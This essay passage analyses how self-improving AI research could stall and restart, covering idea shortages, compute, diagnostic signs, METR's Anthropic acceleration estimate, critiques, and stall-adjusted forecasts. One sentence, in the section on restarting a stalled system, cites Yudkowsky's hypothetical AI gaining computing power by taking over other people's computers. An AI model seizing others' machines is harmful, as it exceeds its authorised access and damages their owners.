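Progress can also look like a staircase, with jumps separated by waits. This can happen when the AI runs out of ideas after each jump and something then supplies more, such as a better model that people have trained. Waiting for a three-month training run can produce the same pattern, but a company can usually predict when a run will end, which it can't do for a missing idea.

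Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart that shows a plateau between two rises. The median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June, stayed there into July, and reached roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart measures how much researchers used AI, so it is only indirect evidence about the supply of ideas.

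A slow fade is harder to notice. The AI keeps finding improvements, but either each one adds less than the last, or k is slightly below 1 and the list gradually shrinks. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-curve. Suppose capability starts at a thousandth of its ceiling and at first doubles every year. On a standard S-curve, it reaches a tenth of the ceiling after nearly seven years, and by then its growth rate has fallen by only about a tenth. Just over three doublings remain, but someone using noisy benchmarks would probably see no slowdown.

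The last path is a long plateau followed by fast growth. The list is almost empty at the AI's present level, but many good ideas lie on the far side of a gap, where k is above 1. Until somebody crosses the gap, this path looks the same as one jump followed by a permanent plateau.

### What can restart a stalled system

More computing power helps an AI that has ideas it hasn't yet carried out. Yudkowsky's AI with the fifty-year backlog gets more computing power by taking over other people's computers. He suggests that ten thousand times as much might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself, which would still cut the backlog to five years. He doesn't expect extra hardware to make up for a program being too weak to improve itself.

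An AI company could get the hardware legally. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips, and they say this is already happening inside AI companies. If an AI stops improving because it lacks computing power but is still useful to customers, the revenue it brings in could therefore pay for the chips it needs to start improving again.

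If a self-improving AI runs out of ideas, people can supply them. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, an average gain of 4.4% each. METR estimated very roughly that each 1% gain in speed took 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, one person working full time would need a little over six months to double the speed.

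METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. People had taken many of the easier gains, so comparing the models with the human average would be unfair. But the contest shows how a field can keep progressing through many small human ideas, even when AI agents add little.

New data can restart progress in an AI that knows of a promising technique but has too few examples to learn it well. These examples would probably accumulate as people used the technique, so progress would likely resume gradually.

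A new paradigm can change the pace more sharply. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores on four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted scores left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This shows that one new approach can raise the pace on many tasks at once, though it was not a recovery from a stall, because AI was already improving before these models appeared.

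If the AI runs out of ideas for improving itself, that need not stop progress in the field. The AI would still write code and run experiments as well as before, and people would still find improvements with its help. The whole field would stall only if people ran out of ideas too, or if something else the field needs ran short.

The same outside progress could make a restart abrupt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued through a two-year stall, the AI would have about eleven times as many chips when the missing idea arrived. Where the number of tests limits the pace of research, eleven months of work would then take one. The restart would be less abrupt if the stall had frightened investors into buying fewer chips.

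### Telling the causes apart

Records of what the AI proposes and how its tests turn out can show why a progress curve has gone flat, which the curve alone can't. The table lists the signs to look for.

| Cause | Proposals | Success per test | Effect of more computing power | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few ideas | Repeat earlier ones | Falls | Very little | New ideas from outside |
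| Poor choice of ideas | Varied, but mostly useless | Low | More successes, in proportion to the number of tests | Better judgement about what to test |
| Too few tests | Varied, with good ones left untried | Steady | Helps at once | More computing power or cheaper tests |
| Shrinking gains | New ones keep coming | Steady, but each success adds less | Helps, but less each time | More research effort or a new approach |
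| A ceiling | May still be varied | Falls to nothing | None | Nothing, unless only the benchmark has a ceiling |

A company that records only the total gain from its AI's improvements can't tell a shortage of ideas from shrinking gains per idea. Suppose 100 tests once produced ten improvements of 4% each, for a total gain of 48%. A year later, 100 tests bring a gain of only 8%. If the AI found two improvements of 4%, it is running short of ideas that work. If it found ten improvements of 0.8%, it has plenty of ideas, but each adds less.

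The most direct way to find out what a laboratory lacks is to give it more of one resource. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling the computing power would help nearly as much as doubling both, the laboratory is limited mainly by how many tests it can run.

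A company could also investigate a stall by comparing the effect of adding copies of the AI with the effect of adding people. If neither helps, the company probably can't run enough tests. If adding people helps but adding copies doesn't, the AI has probably run out of ideas of its own. The company should repeat the comparison after any large increase in computing power, because the AI may work through its backlog of untested ideas and then have nothing left to try.

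### Measuring a whole company

Outsiders rarely see records this detailed. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft proposed requiring AI companies to report broader figures. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), these include the share of research that AI has automated, the pace of progress, the division of research spending, and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. The figures are most useful together. For example, if automation rises while the pace stays the same, AI labour probably isn't the main limit on progress.

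Anthropic published the first of these figures in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising only the general direction. The share rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August, but at the time of publication Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Claude may have been leading mostly routine work, or something else may have been holding the research back. The index also doesn't measure what share of the new ideas came from Claude.

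Another indicator is how often the AI succeeds. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic had a language model sort coding problems by difficulty, and that Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended ones rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. This is strong evidence that Claude got better at the problems people gave it, but weaker evidence of renewal, because people chose the problems.

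In November, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

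If both numbers are correct, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. A stall that left Claude as useful as it is now would not, by itself, reduce the pace. Even if Anthropic lost all of Claude's help, it would still progress about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The estimate includes unreleased models, which makes a large difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise the same pace as before. Someone with the internal data sees a steeper line. The public record can therefore look like one jump and a plateau even while the company is still speeding up.

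METR's estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times during the investigation.

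Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing exactly what was driving the speedup might help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence prevents outsiders from checking for the signs in the table. Even basic facts about how developers use their computing power are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments in 2024, whereas the press report that Whitfill and Wu relied on implies about a quarter.

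Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates of AI's effect. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers such polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its wording and how it framed the questions.

If the figure were right, most of the gain would not show up in the company's overall progress. By Amdahl's law, doing about half of the work twelve times as fast would make the whole job 1.9 times as fast. Making that half infinitely fast would raise the total only to about 2.1. Progress could then level off at roughly twice its old pace, even if the AI kept getting better at the same half. The polls are too unreliable to support this as a forecast, but they show why the company's pace can level off even when each worker gets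 much faster.

### Is the loop strong enough to keep going?

METR's report came seven weeks after Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI feedback was still too weak to sustain an acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because a company can speed up while it adds people and chips every year but slow down if it stops. In a July note on the same model, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR (2026) listed ways an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data or experiments and AI skills that help with only some algorithms. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

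Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. It may be very good at making a model run faster but less useful for designing a new architecture. If so, the growth spurt they describe would end when the easily checked improvements ran out. METR's index would be slow to show this, because it also measures easily checked tasks.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI's figures for its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. At that rate, the chance of completing twenty such tasks in a row is about 5%.

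Naam estimates that the models could complete research tasks of roughly 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and that they did no better in July 2026 than on average over the first seven months of the year. Claude Mythos Preview was equally reliable on METR's coding tasks of about three hours. Naam also points out that, in Anthropic's own data, Claude helped with or led over 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

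The flat trend counts strongly against the expectation that research will be fully automated very soon. It counts less strongly against the claim that AI is speeding research up, because an agent that needs occasional help can still save a great deal of time. The trend is also hard to interpret, because researchers tend to give better models harder tasks, which lowers the measured success rate even when the models have improved, and because the data end in July, just before the sharp rise in OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher.

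Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises other responses. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went very quickly from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems. He argues that both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas, and that in both an AI can check its answers and practise. He calculates that one automated researcher could do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are closer to Naam's view. They find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

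Patel's comparison works well for making code faster, but less well for ideas that require a large training run, because a computer can check a proof far faster than a laboratory can train a model. Fifty times as much thought also need not produce fifty times as many useful ideas. But he is right that a long period of poor performance in one field is weak evidence that AI will stay poor at it.

METR's findings make it unlikely that AI's contribution at Anthropic had already stalled by October 2026, but they don't show where the ideas came from. Claude may be working through a large stock of human ideas much faster than people could, in which case its contribution will shrink when that stock runs down. Or it may be adding important new ideas of its own. The first explanation fits better for now, because METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training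 by itself. In either case, a shortage of tests could be slowing progress. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish who proposed each major improvement, how often proposals worked, and how many good ones had yet to be tried.

### Allowing for stalls in a forecast

Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That estimate makes no allowance for interruptions. To account for stalls, a forecaster also needs to estimate how likely one is, how long it would last, and how the chance of a restart changes over time.

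Suppose a milestone requires four more years of progress at the present pace. Before each of those years there is a 20% chance of a stall, and a stalled system has a 50% chance of restarting each year, so the average stall lasts two years. The chance of no stall is then about 41%. The average delay is 1.6 years, but the chance of a delay of five years or more is about 9%. These probabilities are illustrations, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The example shows why a forecast should give a range with a long tail instead of adding the average delay to the expected date.

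METR found no major obstacle, which is a reason to use a lower probability of a stall for the next twelve months. That result is little help with later years, when AI may have used up today's ideas. The forecaster also has to decide whether the stall affects only the AI's own ideas or the whole field. If people keep progress going at half pace during stalls, the average delay in the example falls to roughly 0.8 years.

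The chance of a restart should usually fall as a stall goes on. Suppose half of all stalls are easy to escape, with an 80% chance of ending each year, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. At the start, the chance of a restart within a year is 45%. If the stall lasts two years, it is almost certainly a hard one, and the chance of a restart in the next year is only about 13%. Evidence about the cause should override this rule. If good ideas are waiting for tests and a large new data centre opens next month, the system may restart soon, however long it has been stuck.

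Progress may resume at a different pace after a stall. If chips accumulated during the stall, the AI may make up some of the lost progress, so that a two-year stall delays later milestones by less than two years. If the stall ended because people found one small idea, the AI may soon get stuck again.
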